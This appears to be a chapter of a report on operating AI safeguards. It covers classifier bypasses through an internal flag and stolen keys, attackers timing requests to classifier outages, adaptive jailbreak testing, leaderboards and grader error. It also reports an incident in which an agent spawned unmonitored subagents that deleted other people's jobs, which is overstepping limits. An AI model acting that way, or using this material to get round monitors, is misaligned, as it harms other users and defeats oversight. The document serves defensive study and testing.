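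The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. Traffic with the flag "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so anyone investigating it later would have to go back to the raw transcripts.

Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors' checks were weak. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a vendor could probably have hired someone planning an attack, for instance as a red-teamer.

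After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Anthropic read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 others. It said it had fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

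This result is reassuring but not conclusive. The screening model can miss harmful transcripts, and without its recall nobody can estimate how many it missed. It screened only the people's messages, so it may have shared the weaknesses of input classifiers. Misuse could also easily have been passed off as red-teaming, which was the explanation given for 378 of the flagged transcripts.

The same report describes a second case, in which a few contractors exploited a weakness to get an API key for Claude Mythos Preview and had unrestricted conversations with it. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. In a third case, an employee whose use of AI was unmonitored gave an agent a broad task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring because of old instructions. Anthropic noticed only when these agents deleted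 other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is other undiscovered gaps of this kind. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, thezvi would think it quite likely that they had bypassed them without a jailbreak. Red-team results don't measure this risk, because red-teamers attack a classifier that is switched on.

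### Finding traffic that skips the check

The simplest remedy is to compare the number of answers the model gives each day with the number of verdicts its classifiers return. The contractor traffic came to about 400,000 exchanges a day, so this comparison would have shown the gap almost at once, provided the operator counted answers from the model servers and not from the log that the flag had switched off.

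Operators can also send a known harmful request through every route into the model, including internal tools and contractor platforms, and raise an alarm if it isn't blocked. This test detects when the system ignores the classifier's verdict, as well as when the classifier doesn't run. Counting classifier runs would miss the first problem.

Reading a random sample of exempt traffic shows who is using the exemption and for what. Anthropic samples small shares of its internal traffic, including 0.02% of the total, though not consistently. At that rate, a sample of the contractor traffic would have contained about 26,600 exchanges. It would have shown that contractors were using an internal exemption, but would probably have missed all 62 of the transcripts that were most important to read.

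Operators can also limit the damage that exemptions do. Blocking and logging should have separate switches, so that nobody can turn off both with one setting. Every exemption should have a named owner, a list of permitted users and an expiry date, and programs that an exempt user starts should not inherit it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted at the end of August 2026, describes wider monitoring of the company's internal agents and controls, then still being built, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

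### Fewer blocks for vetted users

Some exemptions are worth granting to people whose identity and employer the operator has verified. Anthropic has done this since at least May 2025, when it wrote that it manually vetted some users for access to models without the biological classifiers' restrictions. It checked whether each user's organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure.

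Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies the idea to security work. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and building the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
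| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Only the cybersecurity safeguards change, so the usual blocks on biology still apply to vetted testers. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the highest tier together, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

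The case for such programmes is that defenders need many of the same things as attackers. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) explains that a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited, can serve as a blueprint for an attack but also helps a security team understand what to protect. Strict blocks therefore slow defenders down. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Helton argues that agents greatly speed up authorised attack testing, and describes running into Anthropic's new restrictions in April 2026.

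OpenAI offers vetted companies and researchers a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it updated in June 2026 to be "more permissive and more capable" for authorised work. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), the model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference is small, so much of the value to vetted users probably comes from the looser restrictions.

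Vetted accounts are attractive targets for theft, and an employee of an approved firm can misuse one. Anthropic limits the damage from stolen keys by requiring customers to replace them at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the Defense tier will no longer accept long-lived keys and will require a phishing-resistant login method. The two higher tiers already require customers to switch keys off. But organisations mostly attest to their own security controls, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

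Customers can also extend access too far by accident. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. On its developer platform, an administrator has to assign the access to a particular workspace other than the default. If a company in the upper tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit.

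By default, vetted users must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. This is the most important difference from the contractor flag, which removed both the blocks and the records. However, organisations that are already exempt from data retention for certain models can use the whole programme for internal work without retention. If one of their accounts were misused, Anthropic would have much less to investigate.

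Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how they now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Anthropic accepts smaller testing firms on evidence such as staff certifications and a recent client reference, and individuals can join the lowest tier. Still, a new firm without a track record may lose work to an approved competitor, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

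### When a check is down

If a check crashes or times out, the system can let the request through (fail open), which keeps the product running, or block it (fail closed), which guarantees that nothing passes unchecked.

Suppose a filter works 99.9% of the time and protects the chatbot with ten million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. On average, 10,000 exchanges a day arrive while the filter is down. If the system fails closed, it refuses about as many harmless exchanges as the filter wrongly blocks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If it fails open, its overall recall is the filter's recall $r$ times the share of time $a$ that the filter is working:

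$$R = a \times r = 0.999 \times 0.90 \approx 0.899$$

The formula gives a negligible loss because it assumes that harmful requests arrive at random times. Attackers who notice an outage can send all their requests during it, and recall on those requests is zero.

Failing closed gets more expensive with every check in the chain. If a request needs verdicts from five checks that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the system can answer only

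$$0.999^5 \approx 99.5\%$$

of requests. The operator can improve on this by running two copies of each check on separate machines.

The choice can vary across the product and should depend on what an unchecked request could do. There are usually options between letting the request through and refusing it. The shop could use the following plan.

| What has failed | What the shop does | Worst likely result |
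|---|---|---|
| Relevance filter that keeps the assistant on topic | Lets the message through to the other checks | An off-topic answer |
| Classifier for harmful requests | Offers only answers that staff wrote in advance | Some customers get no useful answer |
| Check on refunds | Accepts the request and holds the payment until the check returns | A late refund |
| Log | Answers questions but makes no payments | A late refund |

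If a relevance filter that selects traffic for closer inspection fails, the safe course is to send all traffic to the second check, up to that check's capacity. A filter that keeps an assistant on topic needs a different rule.

Timeouts need the same plan as crashes. Some software lets a request through by default when a check times out, even though the check hasn't approved it. The operator should test for this by switching off each check and seeing what happens to a harmless request and a known harmful one.

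A failure halfway through an action is harder to handle, because it may be unclear whether the action took place. In the Guarded Commits design, the adapter gives each approved action an identifier derived from its approval record. If a payment call fails and the adapter tries again, the payment service can recognise the identifier and avoid paying twice. If an action went through but the record is missing, the system blocks further actions on the same target or requests a new review.

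### Checking an answer while it streams

Most chatbots show an answer as the model writes it, so a check that needs the complete answer finishes only after the user has read any harmful text. Holding the answer back until the check finishes prevents this but makes every user wait.

An operator could run an ordinary guard model on the unfinished text at regular intervals. But the guard learned from complete texts, so it tends to recognise harm late, and it has to reread the growing answer each time. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor for unfinished answers instead. After each new token $t_i$, it estimates the probability that the answer is harmful, given the request $P$ and the text so far:

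$$c_i = \Pr(\text{harmful} \mid P, t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

The system stops the answer once $k$ tokens have reached a threshold.

To train the monitor, the researchers needed labels for individual words. They assembled about 29,000 requests with answers, had a language model label each sentence, and marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. This method is crude because a harmful sentence also contains many harmless nouns, but they found it more reliable than the two alternatives they tried.

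During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and the monitor has to agree with it. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the second scorer's probability of harm and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any token, the training rewards a high value of

$$1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \times c_{\text{tok}}$$

If the complete answer scores 0.9, the value is only 0.28 when no token scores above 0.2, but it rises to 0.82 when one token scores 0.8. The monitor therefore learns to give a high score to at least one token in every answer that turns out to be harmful. In use, it runs without the second scorer.

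The monitor reached an F1 of more than 0.95, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, after reading 18% of the tokens on average, which is comparable with guards that read the whole answer. But the test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, and Fomin's results suggest that accuracy would fall on answers from other sources. The harmful answers in the collection average about 416 words, so 18% of one is about 75 words, which a user may already have seen.

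A short delay can reduce this exposure. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the system always holds back the latest 100, the answer starts two seconds late and then appears at normal speed. The monitor can stop an answer before the user sees any of those 100 tokens. It can't take back anything released earlier, so the delay doesn't help if the harm only becomes clear after several paragraphs. An agent's tool call should never stream this way, because the system may not be able to undo a half-finished action.

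The value of $k$ determines how often the monitor interrupts harmless answers. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000 and its errors are independent. It would interrupt 26% of harmless 300-token answers with $k = 1$, but only about 0.4% with $k = 3$. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because real errors tend to cluster, with one sentence producing several. A higher $k$ also lets more harmful text out before the system stops it.

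### Blocking honest users on purpose

An attacker can use a filter's false positives to block other people's requests when those requests include text the attacker wrote. Suppose the shop's assistant reads customer reviews, and one review contains harmless text that the filter wrongly flags. The filter then blocks every question for which the assistant retrieves that review. If this happens for 5% of questions, the filter blocks 50 times as many questions as it would at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker needs only permission to post a review, and never sees the filter's scores.

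Checking each source separately prevents most of this damage. If the filter flags a review, the system can drop that review and answer from the remaining documents. It should refuse the request only if the filter flags the customer's own message. The log should record which text caused each flag, so that staff can see when a single review has caused hundreds of blocks. The shop should avoid automatically suspending customers for text they didn't write.

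An attacker can also overload a check. Suppose a classifier can handle 200 requests a second, customers normally send 120, and an attacker adds 100. The classifier can't finish 20 of the 220, or about 9%. If the system fails closed, it refuses those requests, including some from honest customers, which helps an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service. If it fails open, it lets them through unchecked, which helps an attacker who wants to get something past the filter.

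Limits on each account make the attacker's requests fail before other customers' requests do. An attacker with many accounts can get around these limits, so it also helps to reserve some capacity for established customers. In a cascade, the second check needs spare capacity too. If the operator sizes it only for the usual share of escalated traffic, a sudden increase can overload it.

Guarded Commits accepts this trade-off for actions that nobody can undo. An attacker who controls the agent can stop every merge or payment, but the people responsible will notice and can still act by hand. A delayed refund is much easier to put right than a fraudulent payment. But a delay may itself harm a hospital or a company under attack, as it did when a model's refusals slowed Hugging Face's response to its breach. Such users need to arrange and test an alternative beforehand, such as vetted access or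 a second model.

Falling back to a less capable model, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, makes each false positive less disruptive. SecurityWeek reported that in Anthropic's own applications, the older Opus 4.8 likewise answers requests that Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers flag. Developers who call the models directly may have to build this fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises them to detect blocks, retry with Sonnet 4 and log each incident to find patterns in the false positives. The fallback needs its own safeguards, and the operator should count its traffic like any other, or it becomes another way to bypass the check.

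## Testing a guardrail system against attackers who adapt

A check that runs on every request can still fail against an attacker who studies it. Many published results for guardrails come from fixed test sets, whose attacks cannot change in response to the defence. A real attacker changes a refused request and tries again, so operators have to let testers do the same to find out how well the system will resist attacks.

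### Why fixed test sets mislead

Suppose the shop's filter blocks 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks, so the test gives an attack success rate of 1%. That is the rate for an attacker who picks attacks from the list at random and doesn't learn from the results. An attacker who adapts will keep using one of the ten that work after finding it, and will then succeed nearly every time.

Developers also improve their filters against the lists of attack prompts they have. After a few rounds, a good score may show only that the filter catches the prompts on those lists, as with the guard models that did much worse on new prompts than on public ones. In *STACK* (2025), a study of attacks on safeguard pipelines, a classifier cut attack success to 0% on one dataset, but the researchers still got past the pipeline by attacking it in stages.

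### A test plan

The table shows how the shop could test its refund assistant.

| Step | In the shop |
|---|---|
| State the harm and the attacker's access | A customer with an ordinary account, who can't see any scores, gets a refund larger than the price of the order |
| Test each part | Test the fraud classifier, the model's own refusals and the refund cap separately, with the others switched off |
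| Test the whole system | Use the same chat window as customers, with payments in test mode |
| Let testers adapt | Give outside testers the design documents and two weeks, and pay them for each success |
| Measure harmless traffic | Run 10,000 honest messages through the same version and count the wrongful blocks |
| Repeat after every change | Rerun the recorded attacks each time, and bring testers back after a large change |

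The first step is to define what counts as a failure, specifically enough to test. Anyone can look up whether a payment exceeded the price of an order, but a rule like "the assistant must not misbehave" is too vague to check. Actions are easier to test than harmful text because someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and those judgments are often wrong.

An operator shouldn't treat results for one part of a guardrail system as results for the whole system. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, but the figures don't include the classifiers around the model. Multiplying the parts' results doesn't give a reliable figure for the whole system either, because different checks often miss the same attacks.

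Attackers can take as long as they like, whereas testers have only two weeks. An operator can partly make up for this by telling testers things an attacker wouldn't know, such as which check stopped each attempt. The test will then overstate what an ordinary dishonest customer could do, but it will give a better estimate of what a determined attacker could eventually do.

The same test should include harmless traffic, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Otherwise, an operator could pass the security test with a strict threshold and then launch with a looser one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on 1 December, that credits models for helping with harmless requests as well as for refusing dangerous ones. Four of its five tests are public, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth itself to check whether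 models still refuse under common attack techniques.

Rerunning recorded attacks after the system changes shows whether an old weakness has come back, but finding weaknesses the change created requires new attacks. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra, testing it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated attacks.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

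$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an attack would succeed every three or four days on the chatbot that receives 100 harmful exchanges a day. An operator who wants to claim a rate below 0.01% needs 30,000 attempts without a success.

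The attempts also have to be independent. If testers reword each of 20 ideas 50 times, they have made 1,000 attempts, but all the versions of one idea may succeed or fail together. In that case the test gives only as much evidence as 20 attempts, and the limit is about 14%.

Even when attempts are independent, the rule doesn't cover attackers who learn. It holds only if future attempts come from the same mix as the tested ones, but an attacker who has studied 1,000 refusals will choose the next attempt differently. Once an attempt works, the attacker will repeat it, and the success rate will jump. The rule can't be used to predict how long the attacker will take to find that first success.

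### Every system broke, but some took longer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures how long that search takes. Its testers act as attackers and work with AI companies to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that the testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

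The time needed had risen, however. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, while the later one took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. A tester who stopped after six hours would have reported no universal jailbreak for the later system.

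The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, so it does not show a trend across the industry. Part of the gap may exist because the first system had a known weakness that nobody had fixed. Biology is also one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute often found it much easier to get past safeguards in other subjects. Basic attacks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

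More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so buyers shouldn't assume that a smarter model comes with better safeguards. In a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four frontier models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 known attack techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and generated 1,000 random combinations. An experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. The researchers tried these combinations on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

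An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of these five subjects. An attack that worked on 70% would not count, but it would still be a serious problem.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
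| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who chose the attacks. But the random attacks did best on the same models and subjects as the expert's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models. Cheap automated testing can therefore help an operator find weak points, even if it greatly understates how often an expert's attacks would succeed.

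The average cost is the amount spent on using the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and it leaves out the labour of building them. The researchers also made a more detailed estimate, which has three main parts:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

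The estimate allows for near-duplicate attacks and for the extra attempts needed to confirm that an attack is reliable. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. These ranges exclude biology, where no attack on either model met the standard. The headline claim that two models were broken for under $300 therefore depends on how the cost is estimated. The ranking of the models is more robust, since it stayed the same at every setting the researchers tried.

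FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates its result when it says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The $58 is the average cost of an attack that works in at least one subject, and the technical results list no universal jailbreak for biology. The announcement also calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", which is a more careful way to present the results for the two models that withstood the attacks.

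That caution is needed because, by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of random attacks could be universal jailbreaks even when none of 1,000 succeeds. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of that is 300,000. The expert's 500 failures make that many unlikely, but they can't rule out a few working combinations.

A more important gap is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them for every request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems. The test also covered only chat requests, so it gives no evidence about agents with tools.

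The result for Fable 5 also describes the system only at the time of the test. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and that Anthropic made it available again on 1 July, after the weakness was addressed. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later and got a good result from a system that had just been repaired. Repeated testing should lead to such repairs, but the same test in early June might have gone differently.

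Updates can also make some weaknesses worse. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many as before or more, so a retest of biology alone would have shown only the improvement.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, with the leaderboard. The standard covers cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get usable help from the model on these subjects. The attacks include combinations of techniques, because a filter that stops each technique separately may miss two used together.

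Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including independent filters on input and output, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and probes that read its activations. They also want filters to consider earlier messages, since a harmful purpose may become clear only over the course of a conversation. Other companies already use these defences, so FAR.AI regards failure to meet the standard as a matter of engineering and investment.

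The standard is most useful for ruling products out. A model that fails it is open to attacks that competitors already stop, and a government could reasonably refuse to buy it for sensitive work. Passing is much weaker evidence about a model's security, because Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks. An operator who has met the standard still needs to carry out the fourth step of the test plan.

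### Newer models and different measures

FAR.AI's July results cover models that are now a generation old. Gray Swan, a security company, tested newer models in November 2026 for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its chemical weapons test, 1.4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. In the biological test, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. The tests include attacks that run over several messages. Gray Swan's tracker and FAR.AI's use different attacks and criteria, so the new figures can't show whether either model developer has improved since July.

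Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models for prizes. According to its figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. A test with five randomly chosen participants would have a 22% chance of including none of these people, so its result can depend on who the testers are.

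These studies use four measures, which can't be converted into one another.

| Measure | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1.4% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's chemical test | Depends on who chose the attacks |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.005 for Anthropic's production classifiers | Often based on very few discoveries |
| Expert hours | 10 minutes and over seven hours in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | Depends on the expert's skill and luck |
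| Money | $58 for Grok 4.5 on FAR.AI's leaderboard | Depends on the attacker's tools and the model's price |

The 1.4% attack success rate can barely be compared with the rate for Anthropic's classifiers, though it is nearly 3,000 times as high. Gray Swan counts each successful attempt, while Anthropic counted only strategies that worked on more than five of eight difficult questions. One such strategy could produce thousands of successful attempts.

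The cost of an attack can be a misleading measure of a model's safeguards. If a company halves the price of its model, attacks on it become half as expensive by FAR.AI's measure, even though the safeguards haven't changed. The measure also leaves out the risk of losing an account, which may deter an attacker more than a $58 bill.

The number of hours an expert needs to break a system is probably the best single guide to how it will do against an attacker who adapts, because the expert adapts too. This is expensive to measure. The hours also vary a lot from one expert to another, so an operator should use several testers and report the hours spent by those who failed as well as those who succeeded. For routine checks after an update, the success rate of a fixed set of attacks is good enough, as long as nobody presents it as the rate a real attacker would achieve.

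### When the grader is wrong

All four measures depend on deciding which attacks succeeded. A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model grade them. In March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared such graders with human labels on 6,642 answers that four open models gave under several kinds of attack. An automatic grader had already flagged every one of these answers as harmful.

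People agreed with the flag for only 1,437 of these answers, or 22%. The researchers then tested four other graders on a selection of answers, half of them harmful, and their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem, because some graders' scores hardly separated harmful from harmless answers.

This result has limited generality because the selection excluded answers that the first grader had considered safe. It therefore left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and accuracy on everything a model writes would be much higher. The four graders were also fairly old. The result still matters for attack tests, which count the answers that a grader flags, so errors among those answers directly change the reported success rate.

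Grader errors inflate success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Over 10,000 attempts on a model that never gives a harmful answer, it will report about ten successes. If one flag is enough for a test to count an attack as successful, the model will appear to have failed. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack based on repeated attempts had the highest success rate before correction for grader errors and the lowest afterwards.

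The researchers correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, measured against human labels. If a grader marks 60% of attacks as successful and people confirm half of those, the corrected rate is 30%. This removes false successes but doesn't add real ones the grader missed, so the true rate may be higher.

A fuller correction needs people to check some of the unflagged answers as well. Let $f$ be the share of answers the grader flags, $a$ the share of flagged answers that people find harmful, and $b$ the share of unflagged answers that they find harmful. Then

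$$\text{true success rate} = f \times a + (1 - f) \times b$$

FAR.AI's human checks supply an example. Its staff labelled 600 answers, including 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those 400, people confirmed 188 of the grader's 194 flags, so $a$ is about 97%. But they also found 58 harmful answers among the 206 that the grader had passed, which makes $b$ about 28%. If the grader flagged 60% of the answers to some attack, and these shares applied to it, the true rate would be

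$$0.60 \times 0.97 + 0.40 \times 0.28 \approx 0.69$$

FAR.AI's grader therefore probably understated the success of attacks on the weaker models, while the first grader in *A Coin Flip for Safety* greatly overstated attack success. FAR.AI's grader counted an attack as successful only if the answer was helpful, relevant and detailed enough, so it raised few false alarms but missed more successful attacks. The two studies also used different human standards. FAR.AI's staff required specific, usable guidance, whereas the other study's labellers could count an answer as harmful if it tried to comply but got the facts wrong.

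The values of $a$ and $b$ can change with the model, the subject and the attack. FAR.AI's grader missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. Operators should therefore check a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers for each important combination of model, subject and attack. Checking 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers gives a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points on each share.

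Adding more graders is a poor substitute for these checks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request before counting the request as a successful attack. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, one flag gives a 22% chance that the model failed, and ten flags give about a 92% chance that it failed at least once. Since graders tend to repeat their mistakes, the real gain will be smaller, and it is safer for a person to read the answers.

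Human labellers make mistakes as well. FAR.AI had its staff relabel the 84 answers on which they had disagreed with the grader, without showing them the earlier verdicts. The staff changed 18 of their labels to match the grader's. A human check should therefore include a second reader for disputed cases.

### What outsiders can test

An outside tester can find many failures and compare products, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan have done, just by sending requests to public products and seeing how they respond. The same method can measure wrongful refusals, which requires no harmful requests.

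Outsiders usually can't tell whether an attack failed because the model refused or because a classifier stopped it, since the product may show the same message in both cases. They also can't switch off one check to test another, or see whether the safeguards run on every route into the model. For eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractor traffic, and no outside test of the public product would have found this.

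The safeguards may also treat testers differently from other users. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse requests more readily from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Someone who sends thousands of harmful requests is likely to be flagged, and may then be testing a stricter system than a new attacker would face. Outside testers could therefore overestimate how well the safeguards work. Providers can avoid this by setting up authorised test accounts that the system treats like ordinary ones.

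Testing without permission also carries risks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, describes inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that keep weaknesses secret, and usage policies that forbid the requests a tester has to send. Legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their normal reporting schemes. Gleave leads FAR.AI and so has a stake in better access, but the suspended accounts support the complaint.

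Buyers also have trouble comparing what companies publish about their own tests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes some shared principles, but companies still choose their own measures. A buyer can at least ask which version the company tested, who tested it and for how long, what access the testers had, and whether they could change their attacks after each failure.

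A customer that builds on somebody else's model can test more than an outsider can, because it controls its own filters, tools and spending limits. The shop can't inspect its provider's classifiers, but it can switch off its own fraud filter in a test environment to see how much protection the provider's safeguards give. It should get the provider's written permission first, because a burst of fraudulent refund requests may lead the provider to suspend the account, which would take the real assistant offline.

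## Responding when a safeguard has been bypassed

Testing won't find every weakness before an attacker does. After a bypass, the operator has to stop the harm, repair the safeguard and find out who else used the same weakness. A hurried repair can cause new problems.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The table shows one way to divide the work of responding when a customer has persuaded a shop's AI assistant to refund a kettle that was never broken.

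| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The employee on call | A report, an unusual account or an unexplained payment |
| Confirm | A security specialist | The same result from a second attempt on the current version |
| Contain | The employee on call, without waiting for a manager | One confirmed success, or a credible report if the possible harm is severe |
| Repair | The team that runs the failed check | A log that shows which check failed |
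| Retest | Someone who didn't make the repair | Results for the reported attack, variants of it, older attacks and harmless requests |
| Disclose | A senior manager with legal advice | Who lost what, and whether the repair works |

A containment step needs less evidence if it is easy to undo. A shop can hold all refunds for an hour on suspicion alone, but it should confirm the fraud before it closes an account. Large AI companies spread these decisions over more people. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

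### Harm that no single message shows

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as examples an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and espionage or extortion campaigns made up of many small tasks.

An operator can combine weak signs by comparing how likely each request $x_i$ is to come from an attacker and from an honest user. If the requests are independent once the type of user is known, the odds multiply:

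$$\frac{P(\text{attacker} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{honest} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{attacker})}{P(x_i \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to send a given suspicious request. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is only 0.003%. After twelve, it is about 84% if the requests are independent. Real requests aren't, because an honest security researcher may send all twelve for the same reason. A person should therefore review the account before anyone closes it.

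Operators can also use slower models to recheck stored conversations, since no user is waiting. Anthropic did this with its contractors' messages after it found the gap in its classifiers. This review is especially useful after a new technique is discovered, because the operator can search for earlier uses of it. But if an attacker first used the technique 45 days ago and the log goes back only 30 days, the operator can't search the first 15 days.

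Users and bounty hunters report bypasses that monitoring missed. In June 2026, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Customers who forbid storage

Many businesses have contracts that require the AI provider to delete their requests and answers immediately. This arrangement, known as zero data retention, rules out most monitoring across requests. The provider could keep a running risk score for each account without keeping the traffic, but nobody could then check why a score was high or search old traffic for a new technique.

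Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, including when the models are offered through other companies' clouds. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Banks, law firms and drug companies still objected, because rules limit who may see some of their material.

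*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise, announced by Anthropic in September 2026, in which the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen credentials. They send any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

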